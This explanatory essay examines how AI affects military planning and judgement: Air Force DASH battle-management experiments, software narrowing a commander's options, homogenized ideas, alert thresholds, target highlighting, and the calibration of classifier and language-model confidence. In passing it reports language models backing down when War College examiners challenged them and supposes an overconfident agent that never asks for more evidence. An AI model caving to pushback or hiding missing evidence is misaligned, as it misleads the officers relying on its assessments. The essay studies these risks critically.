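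DASH-1, in April 2025, dealt with the first part of the problem, working out which actions towards something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. These ranged from striking it to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's official account, reports that American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through similar ones with software from four companies and one military team. With the software, average decision time fell seven-fold and the number of valid solutions tripled. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone.

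Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* also describes the staff always using the AI second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a seven-fold one. The Air Force said the software's errors were "on par with human error", which is hard to interpret without knowing how often the humans were wrong.

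DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, had seven teams, six of them from industry. The task was to match weapons to targets. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to figures Space Force Major General Robert Claude gave reporters (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The AI was about 400 times as fast per course of action.

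Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The general described the errors as subtle. In one example from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A tired officer could easily miss this, because the plan looks normal unless one considers the clouds. The general blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in every relevant factor and check.

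The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more positive, reporting that the software was about as accurate as the humans and generated 30 times as many options. Both accounts can be true, since the humans' plans may also have had faults. In one case, according to the article, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

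It also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That makes 300 solutions per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 210 of the 300 would work and 90 would not. At 90 per cent, 30 would still fail. (The Air Force did not say whether the 70 per cent figure came from either of these two tools, so this is an illustration.)

If a staff received 300 solutions to each of twenty problems in an hour, it would have three minutes per problem, or 0.6 seconds per solution, so nobody could check them all. The staff would have to rely on a shortlist, which would help only if the software ranked valid plans above invalid ones. If the software chose ten plans at random from a pool that was 70 per cent valid, about three would fail on average, and the chance that all ten would work is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. The 300 solutions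 also need not be very different. For example, pairing each of fifteen aircraft with each of twenty munitions gives 300 options, all of which are strikes.

### DASH-3 and what followed

The third experiment, in autumn 2025, required complete plans, including the refuelling, jamming and other support that a main action needs. British, Canadian and American personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that humans took around 19 minutes and that only 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent for the best tool. The tools were up to 90 per cent faster.

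The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Its account does not give the criteria for viability, the number of plans or the names of the companies. It compares the best of seven tools with the typical human and gives no results for the other six.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the humans forgot some of what they had read. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software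 could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

These caveats explain much of the humans' 48 per cent figure. They cast less doubt on the 97 per cent figure, because war also involves unfamiliar problems and stress, and remembering 20 pages is the kind of task people would want software to do. But DASH-3 can't show that developers had fixed the kind of error seen in DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. People introduced airfield closures and delays by hand instead.

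In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in an experiment called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third built a plan around each resulting pair, in order of rank. One captain said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. However, if the first tool does not recommend an action, the other two will not match it with a capability or plan it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data were still being analyzed. Another DASH followed in July 2026, and the official report on it, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no performance figures.

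### The triage trap

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, thinks AI can take a choice away from a commander without anyone noticing. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander with minutes to act, looking at a screen where software has highlighted one building. Other targets, and the option of not striking, were dropped earlier in the process. The commander can approve or refuse, and may believe this is the whole decision.

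Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias. An officer who sees four targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it has a problem that training in scepticism might cure. Scepticism is less useful to an officer who sees only one target, because it cannot supply the other three. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show alternatives and competing explanations, even if this costs time. (He also fears that speed will displace restraint.)

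Talbert gives an example from his own experience. In a training exercise, an AI system watching hotel cameras failed to recognise a role-player who slipped out of a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise, and it ranked that camera's video below others. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof, and it concerns where people looked rather than which plan they chose. He has no measurements of how often good options disappear.

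In Ohlund's account of DASH-3, a bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and its own need for tankers, jamming or cyber support. A human staff has time to work through a few of these combinations, while a machine can explore many and keep several open as the situation changes. Human staffs also filter out ideas before the commander hears about them, probably without leaving a record. For both reasons, giving a commander ten options looks like an improvement on the usual three.

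This reply works only if the extra options reach the commander and differ from one another. On the first point, Ohlund somewhat supports Talbert. He explains in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that in the more automated arrangement the computer will do the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" and the human will "just make some final decisions".

There is little evidence on how AI affects how much the options differ from one another. In its call for bids for the experiment on battle plans, posted on BidNet Direct, the Air Force said it wanted to measure missed opportunities for decisions, speed, errors, the operator's confidence and the software's technical attributes, but it did not list how much the options differed. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) does measure this, across 50 synthetic scenarios. One of the methods it tests draws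 eight candidate enemy responses and returns only the one with the highest score, so a planner would not see the other seven.

The DASH results show that AI increases the number of options, but it is still unclear whether it widens their range. A system could easily offer forty ways to strike a convoy without ever suggesting a roadblock. One advantage of software over a tired human planner is that it can store every option it rejects. A commander could then ask for the best option that doesn't involve a strike, provided that the system has generated one and its interface supports the request.

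### What happened when officers asked a chatbot first

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific, held at the US Army War College in July 2025, in which one team could use Donovan, a system running GPT-4o. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked good but ignored limits on resources. The players took thirty minutes to notice, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team had anchored on the first answer and nearly lost the game because of it.

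In the other exercise, students drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. The AI's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the students' final one. Neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot raise considerations for which it has no precedent, and that no amount of prompting will change this. But they call their evidence anecdotal, and one exercise with a model from 2024 can't support so general a claim. Taiwan also has ample precedent in a model's training data, and the students missed it too. The exercise does show that adding an AI to a group doesn't guarantee that somebody will mention what the group has forgotten.

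Asking several models may not widen the range of options either. In early 2026, in a pilot called MilBench, three panels of US Army War College teachers gave four commercial models the college's oral examination. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four models chose the Indo-Pacific when they could pick which US regional command to discuss. All four passed. On a scale that goes up to 4.33, Claude averaged 3.98 and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini averaged between 3.28 and 3.38. The exact grades matter less than the pattern of answers, because there were only eight examiners and they knew they were grading AI.

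Boyce and colleagues think this reflects the amount of public writing about that region. The choice may also be sensible, and they don't report how often human students make it. Still, a staff that consults four models to get different perspectives might get the same one from all four. The models also tended to back down when examiners challenged them. A model that does this as soon as an officer objects is of little use for keeping an unpopular option under consideration.

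### Different people, similar ideas

Civilian studies with more participants have found a similar pattern. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who could use plot ideas from AI wrote stories that readers judged more creative, but that resembled one another more than stories written without AI. In the most extreme result in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), from a toy design task, only 6 per cent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 per cent from people who didn't. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human-written essays added two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as GPT-4's essays did.

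*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six experiments from four studies and found that help from generative AI greatly reduced the diversity of ideas. The reduction was 0.863 on a scale similar to Cohen's d (95 per cent confidence interval 0.398 to 1.328). If diversity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result without AI would be more diverse than one with AI about 73 per cent of the time. The interval is wide because there are so few experiments.

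Ohlund and Talbert could both be right, at different levels. AI may lead a single headquarters to consider more options than before, but lead fifty headquarters that use the same AI to consider much the same ones. An enemy who has learned what the software tends to recommend could then prepare for all fifty. Something similar may have happened in chess. *AI and jobs* cites a study of 52,000 players in which AI feedback improved individual play but led players towards the same openings.

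None of these experiments involved military plans, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect there. A toy designer wants novelty, but a commander wants a plan that works, and if there is one good place to cross a river, fifty staffs should all choose it. Doctrine already makes officers think alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of the research also covers people who stayed in charge of the task while AI made suggestions. Some planners may instead let the AI write a draft and then edit it. A lieutenant in DASH-3 said that the AI gave her team "a solid starting point to build from" and that some outputs were about 80 per cent of a solution. People who edit a machine's draft may well produce more similar plans than people who ask it for ideas, but that is a guess. Giving the AI several different personas can reduce the similarity, according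 to *Diverse AI Personas*, and a headquarters could easily try it.

### A brigade and a planning team

Some officers have tried AI for planning but chose not to use it to create options. Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division trained language models on military doctrine and gave each staff section its own chatbot. After an exercise in Louisiana, he told reporters that the brigade had not used AI to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, a War College commentary on Donovan, also lists poor geospatial reasoning among that system's faults. The DASH tools had to handle routes and distances too, but their makers designed them to do so.

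Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* reports that the brigade used AI for paperwork rather than tactical planning. The staff could send out a warning order within half an hour of receiving orders from division, and the battalions finished their own orders 72 hours ahead of time. Bell said this gave the staff more time to wargame their plans. AI may therefore have improved the brigade's options by giving people time to think of them, even though it didn't propose any. Bell was describing his own unit's experience, and nobody compared it with a brigade that let AI draft the options.

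In the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found from surveys and usage data that students used it mostly at the beginning, during mission analysis, when a team works out what the problem is, and less in the later steps. Students also relied on it more outside their own field. An artillery officer playing a logistics planner was eager to ask it questions, while people working in their own specialities found its answers redundant and often asked the person next to them instead.

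This pattern suggests that AI can affect which options are considered even when nobody asks it to suggest any. Mission analysis sets the objective and constraints that the staff or the software later uses to develop courses of action. If a chatbot helps to define the task as "stop the resupply column", people will then look for ways to stop a column and are unlikely to consider making a telephone call.

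The two colleges give conflicting advice about timing. Chapa and Cantu want teams to compare their work with AI recommendations at set checkpoints in every stage, because otherwise people forget about the tool. Wilcox and Metcalf want humans to think the problem through before asking the AI anything. A team could follow both by writing down its own options before asking the AI for others. The Marine students might find some of the answers redundant, but the Army team would have had its own plan to compare with Donovan's.

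## How does AI change which risks stand out?

Every way of stopping the convoy carries risks, and a commander with little time will mostly weigh the ones on the screen. Suppose the screen uses a red triangle to flag a 20 per cent chance that the drone over the road will run out of fuel before its replacement arrives, but doesn't show the 2 per cent chance that an air strike would kill 40 passengers. Multiplying each probability by the harm gives an expected loss of 0.2 of a drone and 0.8 of a human life. The software flags only the fuel risk because it gets a reading from the drone's fuel gauge every second, while nobody has counted the passengers, so it has no figure for them.

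Software mostly directs attention through alert thresholds, ranked lists, highlighted objects, colour codes and single-number scores. Each can make a small risk prominent or hide a large one, and users often don't know who chose the settings.

### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose a force runs a detector over satellite images of 10,000 sites, 100 of which hide a missile launcher. With a low alert threshold, the detector catches 90 per cent of the launchers and falsely flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 sites. With a high threshold, it catches 70 per cent of the launchers and falsely flags 0.5 per cent of the other sites.

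| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers caught | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 50 |
| Sites flagged | 585 | about 120 |
| Share of flags that are real | 15% | 59% |

At the loose setting, the detector catches 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of other sites. Yet only 15 per cent of its flags are correct, where many people would expect about 90 per cent, because harmless sites outnumber launchers by 99 to 1. The share of sites that are threats, called the base rate, matters as much as the quality of the detector. If the manufacturer tested the same detector on a set of images in which half showed launchers, about 95 per cent of its flags would be correct. If the force moved it to a region with 10 launchers among 10,000 sites, that figure would fall below 2 per cent.

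Analysts see the detector's false alarms because they have to check them, but nobody gives them a list of the launchers it missed. The strict setting will therefore seem better to them, since most of its flags are right, even though it misses three times as many launchers. Whoever sets the threshold decides which kind of error the staff see, and staff complaints will tend to push the threshold up.

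The best setting depends on what happens after a flag. Going from strict to loose finds 20 more launchers but adds about 445 false alarms, or 22 for each extra launcher. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends a drone to take a second look, but it is appalling if a flag puts the site on a list for bombing. A threshold that engineers chose for sending drones could easily stay in place when staff start using the flags to list sites for bombing.

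Staff time also limits how many launchers are found. If each flag takes ten minutes to check and the staff have 20 hours, they can check 120 flags. At the strict setting, they check every flag and find about 70 launchers. At the loose setting, checking flags in random order, they find about 18. Ranking the flags by score solves most of this problem, because the top 120 are roughly the ones that would have passed the strict threshold. However, the threshold then depends on when the staff run out of time, and nobody has chosen it. The site ranked 121st goes unchecked that day even if it scores almost the same as the one above it.

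*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested AI as a replacement for the first of the two people who read each scan. The AI caught as many cancers as human first readers did, but at the threshold the researchers had fixed beforehand it raised more false alarms, and the accuracy of the final decisions was 80.8 per cent instead of 85.0. The second readers' odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI as when it came from a person, so they were not simply deferring to the software. The study also describes two other evaluations in which AI halved the number of first reads or independent reads by people, but disputed cases needing a further opinion rose by 38 per cent in one and 11 per cent in the other. Adjusting the threshold in advance could avoid the 11 per cent rise. Hospitals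 can make such adjustments because they eventually learn which cancers they missed, whereas a military force may not learn that it missed a launcher until the launcher fires.

### When software highlights some targets

The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes an exercise in California in which software on small drones helped soldiers search for threats beyond their line of sight. People who follow the boxes such software draws may overlook a more dangerous threat that the software hasn't marked.

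Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this for the US Army. Eight Army personnel and eight civilians played scouts, searching for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. An arrow on a simulated helmet display pointed to every tank and half the mines, but never to a soldier. On a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier, with no arrow pointing to it. The researchers made the device stand out from the background more than the other targets, and told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else.

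Participants found the device 72 per cent of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53 per cent of the time when it was near a tank marked with an arrow. As intended, the arrows helped participants find marked mines much faster than unmarked ones. Participants with military experience gained no more from the arrows than civilians did.

The design probably exaggerated how often the arrow made people miss other objects. Participants could report only one object per trial, so their search ended once they followed the arrow to the tank and pressed the button. A real scout could report the tank and keep searching. The comparison also can't separate the effect of marking a target from the effect of its type, because the marked targets were all tanks and the unmarked ones all soldiers.

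Later experiments found effects of different sizes. In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) had people play a video game in which they watched an area and clicked on threats. Highlights marked some of the common threats but never the rare ones. When rare threats appeared repeatedly, highlights led to only a slight trend towards missing them. When each player met only one rare threat, highlights clearly increased misses, even if they gave no useful information. In a virtual-reality version, useful highlights had much the same effect as before, but useless ones did little harm.

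*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) provides the main counter-evidence. In the study, 40 active-duty US soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality, deciding whether to shoot an approaching soldier or let him pass while also reporting any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Marking the approaching soldier with a yellow box or a soft glow did not noticeably reduce the share of civilians they reported, which averaged 87.5 per cent across all conditions. The researchers suspect the task was too easy. The civilian kept moving, could appear in only four windows, and was there on 80 per cent of trials, so participants knew to look. The software also put boxes around some civilians by mistake, which may have taught the soldiers not to rely on it.

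A more recent dissertation, *Enhancing visual search performance*, comes closest to repeating the original experiment. Participants looked for ordinary objects such as bottles and rocks, and occasionally for an improvised bomb that the software never marked. They could pick out both objects on the same trial. In the first of three experiments, they missed the bomb 48 per cent of the time when the software marked the ordinary object and 43 per cent when it didn't. The difference was in the same direction on a desktop monitor, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality, but it could easily be chance even when all three experiments are combined (p = 0.14). *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (Warden, Dawkins and Johnson, 2025) reports a similar search by 35 people wearing headsets. Single accurate markers cut search times by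 about four seconds and errors by about 19 percentage points, but the published results cover only the ordinary objects.

Marking seems to impair detection of an unmarked target more when people expect that target less. The effect was absent when the target appeared on 80 per cent of trials, small and uncertain at 17 per cent, and clear when a player met the target only once. These experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that expectation explains the pattern. If it does, that would be a problem for armed forces, because the threats they most need to notice are often ones they don't expect.

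The evidence of harm is stronger when a highlight marks the wrong thing. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, asked 163 people, most of them online, to look for a letter T among Ls on a background that resembled a mammogram. For one group, a red circle marked the T on 75 per cent of the trials that contained a T, and an L on the rest. That group found the T 89 per cent of the time when the circle marked it and 42 per cent when the circle was elsewhere, compared with 63 per cent for people who saw no circles. When the circle was right only a quarter of the time, a wrong circle did no harm, presumably because people had learned to keep looking.

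The reliable circles raised the overall success rate from 63 to 78 per cent, but they made people worse at finding the targets that the software had missed. An enemy who discovered what the software tends to miss could use that knowledge to hide. Moher and colleagues think people miss more of these targets because they stop searching too soon, which can also happen without software. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that people who have found one target in an image stop looking before they find the next.

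The timing of the marks may also matter. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* points out that radiologists can search in their usual way if they see the software's marks only after their own reading, but marks shown from the start may change how they search.

### Colours and single numbers

A colour code divides a continuous scale into bands. If a map shows threat scores from 30 to 60 in amber and higher ones in red, scores of 31 and 59 look the same, while 59 and 61 look quite different. Colours can also make people feel that they have finished. In *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026), novices guided a needle towards a target in a biopsy training model, with an overlay that turned greener as they got closer to the right line. They rated the colours very helpful, and some said the green reassured them that the needle was in line. But with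 the colours on, the needle ended up further from the centre of the target, and the novices were not reliably faster.

A single number can change how people judge the underlying material. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, teachers marked identical papers accompanied by different reports from software meant to detect AI-written text. They gave lower marks when the report showed a high percentage of AI content. Red highlighting on ordinary, faultless sentences lowered the marks for language even when the percentage was low. The study attributes this to teachers checking whether the alert was right instead of judging the quality of the paper. An officer who sees "threat score: 87" beside a truck might likewise start by checking whether the score is right, although teachers marking essays are only a rough guide to how officers in a headquarters would behave.

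A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of a strike's harm to civilians and civilian objects, and planning software can reduce it to one number. Suppose two proposed strikes both have an estimate of three civilian deaths. The first would hit a depot where three civilian watchmen work every night. The second would hit a house that is empty nine nights out of ten but has 30 guests on the tenth, which also averages three. Watching the house for an hour could establish whether anyone is inside, but a commander who sees only the number has no reason to ask for this. The software could display "usually 0, possibly 30" in almost the same space.

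The estimate also depends on which people and which harms it counts. If software estimates the number of people in a building from their phones, it will miss small children. If the estimate covers only deaths from the blast, it leaves out people who fall ill because the strike destroyed a water pump. A colour code can make these gaps harder to notice. With a limit of five deaths, an estimate of 4.8 would appear in green and one of 5.2 in red, even if the count of people in the building could be off by ten.

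### Risks that drop out

Rare things are hard for software to learn. If one vehicle in every thousand training images is an ambulance, a classifier that never recognises ambulances can still be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so training for overall accuracy does little to correct it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) similarly argues that AI does well in business because business produces plenty of data and chances to practise, while wars are rare and unpredictable. Simulated battles can provide more practice, but only for the kinds of war their designers have imagined.

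Drone footage from Ukraine has presumably made it much easier for software to learn to recognize ordinary military trucks. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the University of Texas's Radionavigation Lab, reports that Russian forces have responded by painting vehicles with vivid stripes. Todd Humphreys of the lab says the paint makes the vehicles look unlike the images used to train the software, though he expects any one pattern to work only until developers retrain the software on thousands of striped vehicles. Until then, the software may fail to mark a striped truck that a person would easily notice.

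People can't be relied on to catch what the software misses, because they are bad at noticing rare things too. *The message matters* summarises research showing that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. It cites estimates that initial screening misses 20 to 40 per cent of breast cancers, partly because they are rare. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, had 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians monitor security-camera footage. Two-thirds failed to notice something unexpected and clearly visible in the area they were watching. Participants missed it more often when it was unrelated to their task.

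Political risks are left out for a different reason. A strike near the border could anger the neighbouring government, or lead villagers to stop telling patrols about roadside bombs. No sensor measures either risk, the harm may take months to appear, and officers would disagree about what unit of measurement to use. In practice officers leave the score blank, and a formula that adds up scores counts a blank as zero. A staff officer could enter a guess of 0.3 for the risk of angering the neighbour, but would then have to defend it in a meeting where everyone else's figures come from instruments.

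Language models may help here because they can describe a risk without needing a number for it. A current model asked what could go wrong with a strike on the convoy would probably mention the neighbouring government within seconds. But it might also list fifteen other risks at one line each, making the loss of an ally look about as serious as a late fuel delivery.

### Can AI prevent strategic surprise?

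Surprise attacks are rare and political, and the attacker does everything possible to hide them. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy who now lectures at MIT, argues that AI will not end them. He begins with missing data. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States did not fly its U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles on the island, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. Developers can fill the gaps with synthetic data, but that data imitates the historical record.

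Good data may not help if leaders refuse to believe it. In 1973 Israel's military intelligence chief was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner connects Pearl Harbor with Handel's paradox, which holds that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes for the attacker. Brenner writes that AI can take the paradox into account but cannot make it disappear.

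Brenner also thinks that politics is harder to forecast than the weather, because governments react to one another's moves and a forecast can therefore change the event it describes. Rival AI systems will probably produce conflicting predictions, and Brenner believes that surprise would become more likely if the systems within one government agreed. Such agreement is plausible, since all four models in the War College's oral examination chose to discuss the same region. Brenner's longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), adds that enemy AI systems may feed a government false data and that politicians may still distort intelligence for their own purposes.

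AI can be very useful against surprise even if it doesn't eliminate it. Brenner accepts that it will improve short-term political forecasting and that a few extra hours or days of warning are valuable. An army that plans to cross a canal next week has to bring up boats and bridges this week, so much of the warning comes from noticing preparations that are already visible. Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, also expects decision-makers to gain from AI in the end, despite the disinformation it helps to spread.

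Brenner's historical cases are human failures, but software might have helped with some of them. A display showing the age of the latest photograph would have shown the CIA's analysts the 38-day gap every morning. A junior officer with a language model could now run a rough version of the Pearl Harbor wargame in an afternoon, without asking the admirals. Brenner also writes that AI can already change people's political views, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can do nothing about closed minds.

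Still, Brenner is probably right that surprise will continue, partly because surprise attacks are rare. Suppose a country suffers one in ten years, and its warning system has a 99 per cent chance of sounding the alarm on the day before the attack and a 1 per cent chance on any other day. It will raise about 36 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 38 will be real. By the time the real one comes, the people on duty may have seen a false alarm every hundred days or so for years, and they may dismiss it.

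Some of those false alarms may have been correct warnings. If the country mobilises after a warning and the enemy calls off the attack, the log would contain an alarm but no attack. An engineer who later used the log to adjust the threshold would count that alarm as an error and make the system less sensitive.

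## How does AI change confidence in an assessment?

Intelligence services use separate scales for likelihood and analytic confidence because the same probability can have very different support. Likelihood is how probable an analyst judges an event or claim to be, and analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that judgement. For example, a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and more study won't change that figure. Someone might also put 50 per cent on a bent coin they have never tossed, but ten tosses could change that estimate a lot.

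A commander can use both the likelihood of a judgement and the staff's confidence in it. If the staff think the fourteen vehicles are probably military but have low confidence in that judgement, another pass by the drone could change their minds. If they have high confidence, another pass would probably use fuel without changing their minds. AI systems produce scores and phrases that people can easily mistake for measures of likelihood or confidence.

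### How intelligence services state their doubts

American analysts follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The British equivalent is PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Each divides likelihood into seven bands:

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
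| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The two scales don't quite match. A 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one. PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure like "55 per cent" would look more precise than it is.

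British analysts rate their analytic confidence as high, moderate or low. They consider the sources behind the judgement, how rigorously they examined those sources, and how complex and fast-changing the situation is. They then explain what uncertainty remains and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The American directive lists similar factors, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

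Readers confuse probability with confidence, according to NIU (2024), a paper that the US National Intelligence University wrote in 2019 and released five years later. It describes years of revised guidance, senior officials who are puzzled, and analysts who seem to choose "moderate" confidence by default. The confusion arises partly because the same facts affect both scales. NIU calls it nonsensical to assess with low confidence that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow. A probability estimate near 0 or 100 per cent needs strong evidence, so the two scales are separate but not fully independent.

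### What a classifier's score means

Suppose a classifier gives one of the vehicles a score of 0.62 for "military truck". This looks like a likelihood of 62 per cent, but it is one only if about 62 of every 100 vehicles with that score really are military trucks. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To check it, someone has to collect old cases in which the truth later came out and sort them by score. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

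| Stated confidence | Vehicles | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 100 | 64 | 64% | 16 points |
| 95% | 200 | 152 | 76% | 19 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap weighted by the number of cases:

(100 × 2 + 100 × 16 + 200 × 19) / 400 = 14 percentage points

This classifier is overconfident, and most of all at the top of the scale, where staff are least likely to check.

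To be useful, a score has to be calibrated and also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property researchers call discrimination. The classifier was right 68.5 per cent of the time overall, so it could have given all 400 vehicles a score of 0.685 and been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could then have used the scores to decide which vehicles to check.

A classifier can also lose its calibration. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91 per cent of machine-learning models got worse over time as their input data drifted away from their training data. They also warn of a feedback loop. If a classifier's detections determine where the drone flies next, the drone will collect more images of the kind the classifier already tends to detect, and the classifier's scores may rise without its accuracy improving.

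Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only a likelihood. A score of 0.62 could come from a sharp picture of an odd-looking truck or a blurred picture of an ordinary one. Another drone pass would probably resolve the uncertainty if the picture was blurred but might not help if the truck was odd-looking, and the score doesn't show which is the case.

A language model's "almost certainly" is harder still to interpret, because the model generates that phrase the same way it generates any other text. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that language models remain miscalibrated in ways that the standard measures, which were developed for classifiers, don't capture. The problem is especially clear when models work as agents and repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help. An overconfident agent assigned to the convoy might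 never request another drone pass, and the analyst would receive an answer with no sign that evidence was missing.

### Long answers and fluent ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's text how likely it is to be right. The researchers showed 301 members of the US public answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, 40 per person, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They also extracted the probability that the model assigned to each answer, but did not show participants this figure.

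Discrimination was measured as how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was between 75 and 78 per cent for the models' own probabilities, but only 59 or 60 per cent for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These readers also tended to overestimate how accurate the models were. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

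Length made things worse. The researchers gave 179 of the participants explanations of different lengths. With GPT-3.5, for instance, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest just gave the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted longer explanations more, but they were no better at spotting the wrong answers. (Their discrimination was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the briefest.)

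Participants gave much lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, participants' ratings were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Selecting those cases simulates a system whose wording matches its internal probability, but doesn't test one. Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not give participants a better one, so their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

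The experiment probably exaggerates how badly people judge AI in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the two older models were right only about half the time. Today's models are far more accurate. Analysts also know their subjects better than the public does. In the experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers no better than other participants did, but that is weak evidence about actual experts.

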